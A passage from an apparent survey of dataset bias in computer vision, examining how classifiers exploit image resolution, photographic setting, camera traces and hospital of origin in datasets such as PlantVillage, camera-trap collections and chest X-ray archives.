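In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed most of the information from the pictures and trained a new classifier on what was left. They used the same three collections and a shorter training run, which gave 82.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
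| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
| A map of which kind of thing is where | 69.8% |
| A written description of one paragraph | 66.1% |
| A written description of one sentence | 63.8% |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

These figures cannot be added up because they overlap. A picture of a mountain, for example, has a typical outline, colour and description, and any one of these may be enough to suggest that it came from Flickr. The figures also do not show which cues a network uses when it has the whole picture.

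The collections differ in almost every respect, and some differences are easy to trace to their origins. YFCC comes entirely from Flickr, where people post holiday landscapes and pictures of their friends. Its pictures are darker on average and contain more kinds of object. DataComp has many products on white backgrounds, possibly because its makers selected pictures that resembled those in ImageNet.

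Zeng and colleagues thought that content mattered more than low-level traces. Their main evidence was that accuracy fell only to 77.4% after they passed every picture through a network that compresses and rebuilds it, which should remove many such traces. But some of their other results fit either explanation. Models trained only on fine detail were nearly as accurate as those trained on whole pictures, and so were models trained on pictures whose 16-by-16-pixel squares had been shuffled. Both kinds of altered picture keep the texture of fur or leaves, along with any traces left by processing.

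### Traces of the original size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found it odd that a network with 7,000 coefficients did so much better than people at a task that supposedly required an understanding of content. They noticed that the datasets differ in the original sizes of their images. Liu and He had resized and cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and wrote that this kept the network from using size directly. But resizing leaves traces, such as blur in an enlarged thumbnail or sharp detail in a reduced photograph.

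Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on 10,000 pictures from each collection, which gave 84 to 87% accuracy, and then ran three experiments.

In one experiment, networks trained to tell datasets apart classified 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. When the textures were originally 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 746 to 831 of them to DataComp. When they were originally 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the networks assigned only 226 to 260 to DataComp and 493 to 571 to CC. Image size clearly affects the networks' answers, but the experiment cannot show how much it matters for photographs, whose content can also affect the answer.

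In another, they reduced all pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again to 224 by 224, to blur the traces of the original size. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points, to between 68 and 72%, which is still twice the chance level. However, the reduction removes real detail as well as traces. The drop is also hard to reconcile with Liu and He's 78.4% accuracy at 64 by 64 pixels, a size that should destroy more of the traces. Liu and He had a hundred times as many training pictures, which may explain the difference. If so, the drop was partly due to too little training data.

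Saleknia and Sabokrou's most striking result came from what they call residual images. They reduced each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size, and subtracted the original, keeping only what the resizing had changed. Networks trained on these residuals reached 88 to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves. The residuals contain the fine detail lost in resizing, including the edges of objects, so Saleknia and Sabokrou go too far in treating them as pure traces of resizing. Large pictures also lose much more detail than small ones, so the strength of the residual almost reveals the original size. The experiment confirms that size is an excellent clue to which collection a picture came from, but that clue is much weaker in ordinary resized pictures.

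The most direct check would be to retrain using only pictures of the same original size from all three collections. None of the three studies of web collections reports doing this.

### What clustering can and cannot find

Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed a different way to compare content. They used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar features to different crops and alterations of the same picture, which should make its features less sensitive to resolution. They compressed the features to 20 numbers per picture and used a standard algorithm to sort the pictures into three clusters by similarity, without using information about which collection each picture came from. Then they matched the clusters to the collections in the way that gave the most agreement.

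The clusters matched the collections for 46.95% of the pictures. The same method recovered the categories of ordinary labelled datasets with 70 to 84% accuracy, and larger versions of DINOv2 did no better at separating the collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that the supervised test greatly overstates differences in content. They describe 46.95% as near chance, which seems to understate the result a little, since it is almost 14 points above chance.

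A bigger problem is that clustering finds the broadest divisions among pictures, which may not be the divisions between collections. Suppose one collection has only soup and churches, and another has only bread and office blocks. Two clusters would probably be food and buildings, each drawn equally from both collections. Agreement between clusters and collections would then be 50%, the chance level, even though each picture's content identifies its collection.

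Four clusters would reveal the difference in this example. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of clusters from two to ten and found no improvement beyond three that would suggest hidden subgroups. But the web has thousands of kinds of subject, so even ten clusters are very coarse.

In one control, they enlarged DataComp pictures with a program that adds plausible detail, then tried to separate the enlarged versions from the originals. Clustering scored 50.01%, no better than chance, while a linear classifier using the same DINOv2 features scored 76.6%. They count this in favour of clustering because both versions had the same content. But the result also shows that clustering can miss a difference that is present in the features, and it could equally miss a difference in content. On the three web collections, a linear classifier using these features reached 66.9%.

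The written descriptions are better evidence about content. A sentence contains no traces of resizing, apart from an occasional remark that a picture is blurry, yet a classifier given one sentence per picture named the original collection 63.8% of the time. The captioning model may describe small pictures differently, but that seems unlikely to account for most of the 30 points above chance. Zeng and colleagues then had a single image generator draw new pictures from those sentences, and a classifier could still name the original collection 58.1% of the time.

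The collections probably differ a good deal in content, and the networks probably also use traces of the images' original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou are right that the 84.7% accuracy does not measure how much the content differs. The experiments so far cannot show how much of that accuracy comes from content and how much from size, because the two kinds of cue overlap.

### Why resolution still matters

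Single-source bias would still be a concern even if resolution explained all of the 84.7% accuracy. A model can use resolution as a shortcut, like any other part of the setting, for example if a developer takes all the mugs for a training set from DataComp and all the park benches from YFCC.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this situation. They used 47 existing networks without retraining them, and labelled each test picture based on the training pictures with the most similar features. They then varied how the pictures were processed, for example by changing the strength of JPEG compression.

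When the training pictures all had one compression level and the test picture had another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. It changed much more when the compression level of the training pictures differed between categories. Some networks often chose a wrong category when the training pictures in the wrong categories had the same compression level as the test picture and those in the right category did not. Sharpening and resizing had similar but smaller effects. People can barely see any of these changes. Networks trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, were affected most. Networks trained without labels, such as DINOv2, were affected least, perhaps because their training includes heavy alterations of colour and framing.

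Cameras also leave traces in photos that networks can use. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, with a recent smartphone and with an older digital camera, then gave the networks one photo from a pair and had them search for its match. One network almost always found the match when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the match, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the photo it was given.

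These arrangements are extreme, and a large web collection usually has many sources for each category. Liu and He measured how much worse a model does when it is trained on one collection and tested on another. They used a task that needs no category labels, in which the network has to recognise two altered versions of the same picture among many others. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error. Training on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures, gave the lowest average error, 1.871 compared with 1.912 for the best single collection.

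## Leaves photographed on a plain background (2015 onwards)

In their experiments, Ramos and colleagues deliberately made photographic conditions differ between categories. PlantVillage, the most studied collection of plant disease photographs, seems to have similar differences by accident.

### How PlantVillage was made

Hughes and Salathé released the collection in *An open access repository of images on plant health* (2015) so that other people could build phone apps to diagnose crop diseases. Two technicians took most of the pictures at agricultural research stations in the United States. Typically they went to a trial field where the crop had a particular disease, picked leaves, laid each one on grey or black paper and photographed it four to seven times, turning it between shots. They used a Sony compact camera on its automatic setting. The technicians worked outdoors, although later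 papers call these laboratory pictures. They sought out both strong sun and cloud because farmers would use their phones in all weathers. Afterwards they cropped away most of the paper and rotated the images so that every leaf pointed upwards.

Hughes and Salathé count 54,309 pictures, while most later users count 54,305 or 54,306. The pictures show 14 crops in 38 classes, each of which combines a crop with a disease or with "healthy". At four to seven pictures per leaf, there are probably only 8,000 to 14,000 different leaves. Five of the crops have a single class. For example, every leaf from an orange tree has citrus greening, and every soybean leaf is healthy. These five crops supply 26% of the pictures, and a model can label all of those correctly by recognizing the crop, without detecting any disease.

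### 99% on familiar pictures, 31% on others

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained two well-known networks on the collection, and the better one reached 99.35% accuracy. They divided the pictures at random into training and test sets, but kept shots of the same leaf in the same set when they had records of which leaf was shown, as they did for about three quarters of the pictures.

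To check that the network had not merely memorised its training pictures, the researchers trained it on only 20% of the collection and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was still 98.21%. This is good evidence against memorising, but not against a shortcut, because the training and test pictures come from the same photographic sessions, whatever the size of each set.

"Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection" (2016) used two altered versions of the collection to test for bias from the way the leaves were photographed. Turning the pictures grey lowered the score from 99.3% to 98.0%. Cutting out the leaves and removing the paper background hardly changed it (99.25%).

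Mohanty and colleagues then collected two sets of pictures, one of 121 and one of 119, from web searches and agricultural advice services. Accuracy was 31.40% on the first set and 31.69% on the second. With so few pictures, the margin of error is about eight points either way, and both figures are probably a little too high because each comes from the model that did best on that set. Still, some of what the networks had learned applied to the new pictures. When the crop was given and crops with only one class were left out, the model identified the right condition for 47.8% of the first set, compared with 22.5% by guessing.

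They concluded that more pictures, and more varied ones, would be enough to raise accuracy substantially.

### Eight pixels of paper

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, thought such a large fall might have another cause, one that more data would not fix. He reduced each picture to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side, and trained a random forest on them. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the pixel values.

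The forest classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly. Noyan compares this with 2.6%, the result of guessing among 38 classes. A fairer baseline is 10.1%, the result of always guessing the largest class (diseased orange leaves), but 49.0% is still almost five times as high. The same procedure gave only 11.7% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds where guessing gives 10%, so the method does not inherently produce high scores.

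The eight pixels can contain some information about disease, although Noyan says they contain none. Corn and squash leaves were too big for one picture, so the technicians photographed sections of them, and some border pixels must fall on the leaf. These two crops make up 10.5% of the collection. Even if the forest classified all of their images correctly from the colour of the leaf, it must still have been right about 43% of the time on the rest.

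The random split probably helped too, since it allowed photos of the same leaf into both the training and test sets. But keeping all photos of each leaf in one set would not remove the clue, because other leaves from that session were photographed on the same paper in the same light.

### Why cutting out the leaf is not enough

The technicians' routine probably explains the 49%. If they photographed all the leaves with one disease in a few sessions, those leaves share the paper and weather of those sessions. A collection can include every kind of weather overall but only one or two kinds for each disease. Mohanty and colleagues noticed that some subsets had very strong colour casts. Automatic exposure may also contribute, since a pale leaf makes the camera darken the whole picture, including the paper.

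Noyan calls this capture bias. Boats are on water for a reason, but nothing about tomato blight makes it occur on dark grey paper.

Capture bias affects the leaf as well as the paper. For each colour, the brightness that a camera records is roughly the light L falling on a surface multiplied by the share R of it that the surface reflects:

$$I_{\mathrm{paper}} = L\,R_{\mathrm{paper}}, \qquad I_{\mathrm{leaf}} = L\,R_{\mathrm{leaf}}$$

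Suppose the light on a cloudy day has 30% more blue, relative to the other colours. The paper's blue value might rise from 20 to 26, and the leaf's from 5 to 6.5. Cutting the paper out of the image leaves the leaf's value at 6.5. If every training leaf with a certain disease has this extra blue, a network can use it to recognise the disease even when the paper has been removed.

Noyan tested the same idea with blur. He gave a random forest only each picture's degree of blur, and it was right 11.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 10.0% when he measured blur on the cut-out leaves alone and 10.8% when he measured it on the paper alone. He concluded that removing the background had left the bias in place.

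This is much weaker evidence than the pixel test. Always predicting the largest class would score 10.1%, about the same as the forest. Blur probably carries a little information, because a forest given an uninformative number would predict classes roughly in proportion to their frequency and score about 5%. But the usual measures of blur depend on the amount of fine detail in a picture, and a spotted leaf has more than a smooth one. Some of the 10.0% could therefore come from the disease.

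However, cutting out the leaves hardly lowered the accuracy of Mohanty and colleagues' network. Noyan mentions this, but not that the same procedure corrected the colour casts. So the network needed neither the background paper nor the casts to do well on PlantVillage. The procedure preserved the leaf's sharpness, shadows and resolution as well as its symptoms, and the accuracy score cannot show which of these the network used.

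Noyan's tests show that a model can predict the class from the setting. They do not measure how much a network relies on the setting when it sees the whole leaf, nor do later tests by other researchers on background patches from eight farm datasets.

### A second source can add a new shortcut

Ferentinos had meanwhile extended PlantVillage with pictures taken in fields, much as Mohanty and colleagues had recommended. The larger collection had 58 classes, and the best model scored 99.53%. The pictures are not public, but Noyan worked out from the published description where each class came from.

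| Where the pictures of a class came from | Number of classes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only from fields | 18 | 31% |
| Only from the laboratory | 28 | 48% |
| Both | 12 | 21% |

In this collection, 28 of the 58 classes were photographed only in the laboratory, on plain paper, and 18 only in fields, with soil and stems in the background. Of the 1,653 pairs of classes, 504 (18 × 28) combine a field-only class with a laboratory-only class. A model can therefore tell the two classes apart from the background alone in 30% of all pairs.

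Suppose a farmer photographs a plant with one of the 28 diseases that appear in the training data only in laboratory photographs. No training picture with that label showed soil. In the version of Bayes' rule that Yang and colleagues used, the setting term for the right disease is therefore zero, and the other terms are multiplied by it. A classifier ideal for the training data would give the right disease a probability of zero, however clear the symptoms. Training pushes a real network in the same direction, though not all the way to zero.

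For these 28 diseases, the extension could make a model worse in the field than PlantVillage alone would have, because the model could learn to treat soil as evidence against them. A model trained only on paper backgrounds has no soil pictures from which to learn this. A random split would not reveal the problem, because these diseases appear only on paper in the test pictures too. Adding field pictures would be safe if each class had the same proportion of them, since the setting could not then be used to predict the class. Noyan recommends planning for this before taking any pictures.

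Researchers still pool collections without such a plan. In *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection*, Kumar, Monga and colleagues (2025) merged PlantVillage with two collections of field pictures. Many of the resulting 101 classes occur in only one of the three collections. They evened out the class sizes by discarding pictures from large classes and adding altered copies to smaller ones, then split the result 80:20 and reached 94.7%. They appear to have split the pictures after copying them, so versions of the same photograph could be on both sides of the split. They describe the model as suitable for practical use but did not test it on pictures from outside these collections.

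### A field can be a single source too

Members of the PlantVillage team also trained a detector for cassava diseases on 2,415 pictures from experimental fields in one district of Tanzania. Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing a mobile-based deep learning model for plant disease surveillance*, tested it on phone pictures of 120 leaves in a Tanzanian field. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of the diseased leaflets it finds) and is low if either is low.

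For leaves with pronounced symptoms, F1 was 0.79 on the original test set and 0.54 on the phone pictures. The detector's diagnoses were still correct 92% of the time on the phone pictures, compared with 94% on the original set, but it found only 39% of the leaflets instead of 68%. For leaves with mild symptoms, photographed with the same phone in the same field, F1 was 0.26. The team had chosen the clearest cases for training, expecting the model to recognize milder ones too. That selection bias seems to have lowered F1 at least as much as the change of place and camera did.

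Plantix, a commercial app for crop diseases, had a related problem. The company behind it employed "picture hunters", who travelled to affected fields and took as many photographs as they could at each one. In *Lessons learned Building a highly-specialized Image Recognition from scratch*, a talk about the app, Labatie (2018) proposed estimating how strongly such pictures are correlated and weighting them accordingly.

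The correlation matters more than one might expect. Suppose the model's successes on any two pictures from a field have a correlation of ρ. For estimating accuracy, N such pictures are worth only

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred pictures are worth about nine, and a thousand are worth about ten.

Taking test pictures from different fields than the training pictures avoids most of this bias. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) did this with 223,073 leaf pictures from 23 fields. Where a disease did not occur in enough fields, it used training and test pictures from completely different seasons.

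### PlantDoc

Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019) wanted *PlantDoc* to be closer to the photographs Indian farmers would take with cheap phones. They could not do fieldwork on that scale, so they downloaded about 20,900 images from the web and kept the 2,598 suitable ones, in 27 classes. They also drew boxes around the leaves and cropped them to make 9,216 leaf images.

A network trained on PlantVillage scored 15.08% on the whole pictures and 19.73% on the cut-outs. Cropping the pictures to the leaves removes most of the surroundings, so the gain would probably be larger if clutter were the main obstacle. Newer networks did better on the cut-outs. All the networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet.

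| Network | Trained on PlantVillage | Trained on PlantDoc cut-outs | Trained on PlantVillage, then on the cut-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 19.73% | 44.52% | 60.41% |
| InceptionV3 | 30.78% | 46.67% | 62.06% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 39.87% | 49.04% | 70.53% |

The last column shows that the paper-background pictures added 15 to 21 points once the network had some field pictures to adjust to. But they lowered a detector's score for finding leaves in a scene from 32.8 to 22.4. This makes sense, because a single leaf fills most of the frame in PlantVillage, leaving nothing to search.

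Singh and colleagues were not plant pathologists and warned that some of PlantDoc's labels may be wrong. They also attributed some classification errors to low resolution and to pictures that show leaves of several classes. A low score on PlantDoc is therefore partly due to flaws in the dataset.

### Laboratory-trained models in 2025 and 2026

Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026) note in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* that researchers still rely heavily on laboratory pictures. The drop in accuracy that Mohanty and colleagues reported in 2016 also persists. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) combined PlantVillage, PlantDoc and four collections from Africa and India, for a total of 167,427 pictures. The table gives the F1 score for identifying the disease, averaged over the classes, as a percentage.

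| Training pictures | Tested on PlantVillage | Tested on PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 99.07 | 12.88 |
| PlantDoc | 34.08 | 58.09 |
| All six collections | 98.87 | 39.64 |

The fall from 99 to 13 overstates the effect of changing the source, because even a model trained on PlantDoc reaches only 58 on PlantDoc's test pictures. Torralba and Efros compared models on the same test pictures, and by that method the loss is 45 points. This is still very large, especially since the PlantDoc model had about a twentieth as many training pictures.

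Nalwanga and colleagues present the rise from 12.88 to 39.64 as a gain from diverse data, but the pooled training set included PlantDoc's own training pictures, and the model scored 58.09 when trained on those alone. Adding some 130,000 pictures from other sources lowered its PlantDoc score by 18 points. PlantDoc supplied only about 1.5% of the pool, so its pictures may have had too little influence on training, and the larger number of classes probably made the task harder. The pool also has the flaw that Noyan saw in the Ferentinos extension, since all the bean pictures come from one Ugandan collection and all the cashew pictures from one in Ghana. Nalwanga and colleagues also call the comparison cross-region and list PlantDoc as Indian, but its pictures come from the web and could have been taken anywhere.

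Models with broader training lose somewhat less performance on field pictures. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) trained seven models on laboratory pictures, and all seven had F1 scores of at least 88 out of 100 on pictures of that kind. On field pictures, two ordinary networks scored 4.3 and 6.3, compared with 1.9 for random guessing. Two models that match pictures with text scored 11.0 and 13.5, and three that write their answer in words scored between 18.3 and 24.6.

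Some of the 65 classes were photographed in only one kind of setting, so a model trained on laboratory pictures could not learn the diseases photographed only in the field. This probably makes the field scores too low. A later comparison in the same work is fairer, though it has at most 23 field test pictures per class. It uses models trained on both kinds of picture and separates classes with a balanced mixture from those with mostly laboratory pictures. For ordinary networks, the gap between laboratory and field scores was 12 points in the balanced classes and 26 in the others, compared with 11 and 18 for models that answer in words.

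Ye, Zhou and Zou (2026) achieved the best result on PlantDoc without any training pictures from it, in *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition*. They adapted CLIP with 16 PlantVillage pictures per class and reached 93.16% on PlantVillage and 56.96% on PlantDoc, where they tested the 21 classes the two datasets share. For PlantDoc, they matched each photograph to written descriptions of symptoms instead of using the classifier they had fitted to the laboratory pictures. The PlantDoc figure is not directly comparable with the F1 scores above, and CLIP's original training data may include some of the test pictures, since both came partly from the web. The result still suggests that relying less on laboratory pictures can improve a model's performance in the field.

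*TinyCNN* (2026) uses heat maps to mark the parts of a picture that most raised the network's score for the class it chose. On PlantDoc, where accuracy collapsed, the marked areas had moved off the leaf and onto the background. This could mean that the network had learned PlantVillage's paper backgrounds, but training on plain sheets may simply have left it sensitive to soil and stems. Retraining with altered backgrounds would test the background's role more directly.

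Performance seems to drop less when the training pictures come from several public sources. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) describes 14 networks trained on 1,366 such pictures and tested on 180 from a commercial orchard. Twelve did worse on the orchard pictures, and the average drop in F1 was 0.21, about a quarter. Retraining all the layers on local pictures raised the best F1 to 0.93, but retraining only the final layer was rarely enough. The 0.93 was measured on pictures from that orchard, and other orchards may need retraining on their own pictures.

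### The keyboard with a plant disease

The PlantVillage team's phone app worked well on leaves, but when someone pointed it at a computer keyboard, it identified the keyboard as a damaged crop. *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, a blog post by an engineer working with the team, explains that the model could not output "none of these" because it was trained as if every picture showed one of the listed classes.

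The arithmetic of the final layer makes this worse. A network usually turns its raw scores s into probabilities with

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

which forces them to add up to 1. With three classes, scores of 3, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of 91%. Scores of −5, −8 and −8 give it 91% too, because only the differences count. A keyboard may look very unlike every disease, but if it looks slightly less unlike one of them, the app can report that disease with confidence.

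This is negative set bias, and it would remain even if the leaves had come from a thousand farms and been photographed with as many cameras. One remedy suggested in the post is an "unknown" class, but it is hard to choose examples for it when almost anything could appear in front of a phone. Two other remedies are presented in the post as more promising. The app could be designed so that people aim at a leaf, and a separate model could first check whether a leaf is in view.

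A later version of PlantVillage adds a class of 1,143 background pictures without leaves, according to *Deep Learning for Plant Identification and Disease Classification from Leaf Images* (2023). If those pictures show colourful scenes, while every leaf in the collection lies on grey or black paper, a network can recognise the new class by the absence of paper. It might then reject both the keyboard and a diseased leaf that is still on the plant.

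## Tests in places the model has not seen (2017 onwards)

When a leaf classifier fails on pictures from a farm, the cause is hard to identify because the background, the camera, the leaves and even the labelling usually all differ from the training data. Wildlife camera traps allow a more controlled test. Each camera stays in one spot and takes a picture when it senses heat or movement, so the background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the framing.

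### The same animals in front of other cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as coyotes, bobcats and birds. They stayed within one region so that the species and plants would be similar across locations. They set aside nine randomly chosen locations for testing and one for deciding when to stop training. At the other ten, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. Unlike the split by class and shop in the Grocery Store dataset, their split kept every picture from the nine test locations out of training.

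They alternated the days because, if they had trained on images from before a certain date and tested on later ones, the plants and animals would have changed with the season even at the familiar locations.

| What the classifier received | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cut out with a rectangle | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cut-outs, counting only the best frame of each burst | 5.52% | 12.06% |

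The error more than doubled at new locations in every row. It rose by 22 points for whole pictures and by 11 for cut-outs of the animal, so a biologist correcting the labels by hand would have half as many extra corrections to make with cut-outs. As a ratio, though, the increase is slightly larger for cut-outs. Cut-outs still show some of the setting, since a rectangle around a coyote includes some grass, and some of the traps used infrared light at night while others used a white flash.

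The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so differences in that mix probably explain little of the drop in accuracy. But each camera had its own mix. A network that recognises the scene at a training location can narrow down which animals are likely there, which it cannot do at a location it has never seen.

Models detected animals at new locations more reliably than they identified the species. Two versions of a detector had a mean average precision of about 77% at familiar locations and 70 to 71% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues took the most confident box from each burst of frames, the gap shrank to less than a percentage point. Many systems now detect the animal first and then classify the cropped image. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders*, this raised the F1 score, averaged over species, by around 25% in one large comparison.

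### More pictures or more places

In a separate experiment with cut-outs, Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each location. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively, so going from half to all of the pictures added only 0.4 percentage points.

More surprisingly, adding training locations did not help much either. The researchers tried 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 locations, and performance at new ones hardly changed beyond two. They still expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten, which seems reasonable because ten backgrounds are few enough for a network to learn individually.

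They also estimated that reaching the same error rate took 500 examples of an animal at familiar locations and 10,000 at new ones. On Torralba and Efros's scale, an example from another location had a market value of 0.05. The figure is rough, because the trend lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation between species.

The yearly iWildCam competition then made the task harder. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes a round in which the test pictures came from a new region with a partly different set of species. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) reported that accuracy sometimes collapsed in a new region, and attributed this to both the new backgrounds and the unfamiliar species. A model cannot name a species that is missing from its list of labels, however well it handles the background, so a single score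 from such a test does not separate errors caused by new backgrounds from errors caused by new species.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that have to work in new conditions, includes a variant of the 2020 competition data. The test reproduces what ecologists want to do: train a model on existing cameras and use it on new ones. The data cover 182 species, and no test location appears in the training set (*Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, 2025). The usual score is macro F1, which averages over species and so gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

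By 2026 researchers mostly approached this task by adapting CLIP. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several ways of adapting one mid-sized version of CLIP. Without further training on wildlife pictures, the model did poorly. The paper's own method had the highest macro F1 at new locations. A rival method that blends the original model with the retrained one did well at familiar locations but gained less at new ones, so ranking the methods by their results at familiar locations would have been misleading.

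*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports the strongest recent result, which comes from outside the benchmark. Its model for African wildlife named the species correctly in 90.1% of pictures from datasets it had not trained on. The 95% interval, 89.4 to 90.8%, comes from resampling whole camera sites, which accounts for the similarity of pictures from the same camera. The detector missed the animal in only 1.6% of the pictures, so most errors were wrong species names.

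Accuracy was between 89.4% and 91.3% in desert, savanna and woodland, which is evidence against reliance on any one habitat. The system may still have relied on features of the individual training sites, because all the test datasets were new and such reliance could have lowered accuracy equally in all three habitats. The classifier had a macro F1 of 0.991 on ready-made cut-outs from familiar datasets, compared with 0.902 on the new datasets, but on the new datasets the system had to find the animals itself.

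*Standing on Open Shoulders* cites an evaluation that tested several camera-trap services on their users' own pictures. The services generally found a low to moderate share of the animals of each species, and the evaluators concluded that most users would still have to check the results.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

In medicine, testing a model in a new place means using images from another hospital. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

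Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a picture came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test pictures and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per picture each identified the hospital with at least 95% confidence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in such a deep network the features for one region also depend on pixels far outside it.

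Knowing the hospital is useful because the pneumonia rates differ so much. Suppose a faint shadow on the lung is five times as likely with pneumonia as without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given the shadow are five times the overall odds at that hospital. This gives a probability of about 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at NIH. A network used in those two hospitals is therefore correct to take the hospital into account and give different answers for the same shadow.

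A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals had an AUROC (the share of positive and negative pairs ranked correctly) of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the network's 0.931 score came from telling the hospitals apart. In nearly three quarters of all pairs of one picture with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai picture above every NIH picture gets all those pairs right, and Zech and colleagues found that it scores 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this rule is useless, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It was apparently no worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana than in the hospitals it was trained on, and scored lower there because it could no longer gain from telling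 hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every group.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on the two hospitals together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
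| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a picture's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on pictures from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on pictures from Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana pictures showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

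Training on pictures from a single hospital removes this shortcut, but some of the loss remains. On Mount Sinai's test pictures, a network trained there scored 0.802 and one trained at NIH scored 0.695. The gap was smaller on NIH's pictures, where the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network 0.717. Some of the loss may come from label bias, because Mount Sinai's labels included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

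A single hospital can also contain several sources. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken with portable machines on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

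Early COVID-19 detectors were close to a worst case of single-source bias, because all their positive X-rays came from one collection and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that the detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from outside sources. They also warned that a test in a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because some clues, such as how technicians position patients, work in both places.

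The fault is partly avoidable. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports clues in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

### Household objects in unusual positions

Bobcats look much the same at every camera in a region, and pneumonia does not vary between hospitals the way stoves vary between countries. Household objects are harder to test because the objects themselves differ from place to place, although the best-known test of them began with the setting.

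In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tried to break the usual link between objects and the way people photograph them. They asked people to photograph objects at home, and assigned the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint at random. They provided no training set. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) quotes them as saying that collecting training and test pictures separately may avoid correlations that large models can use but people cannot detect.

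Models did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the comparison with ImageNet uses 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from the 113 categories that the two datasets share.

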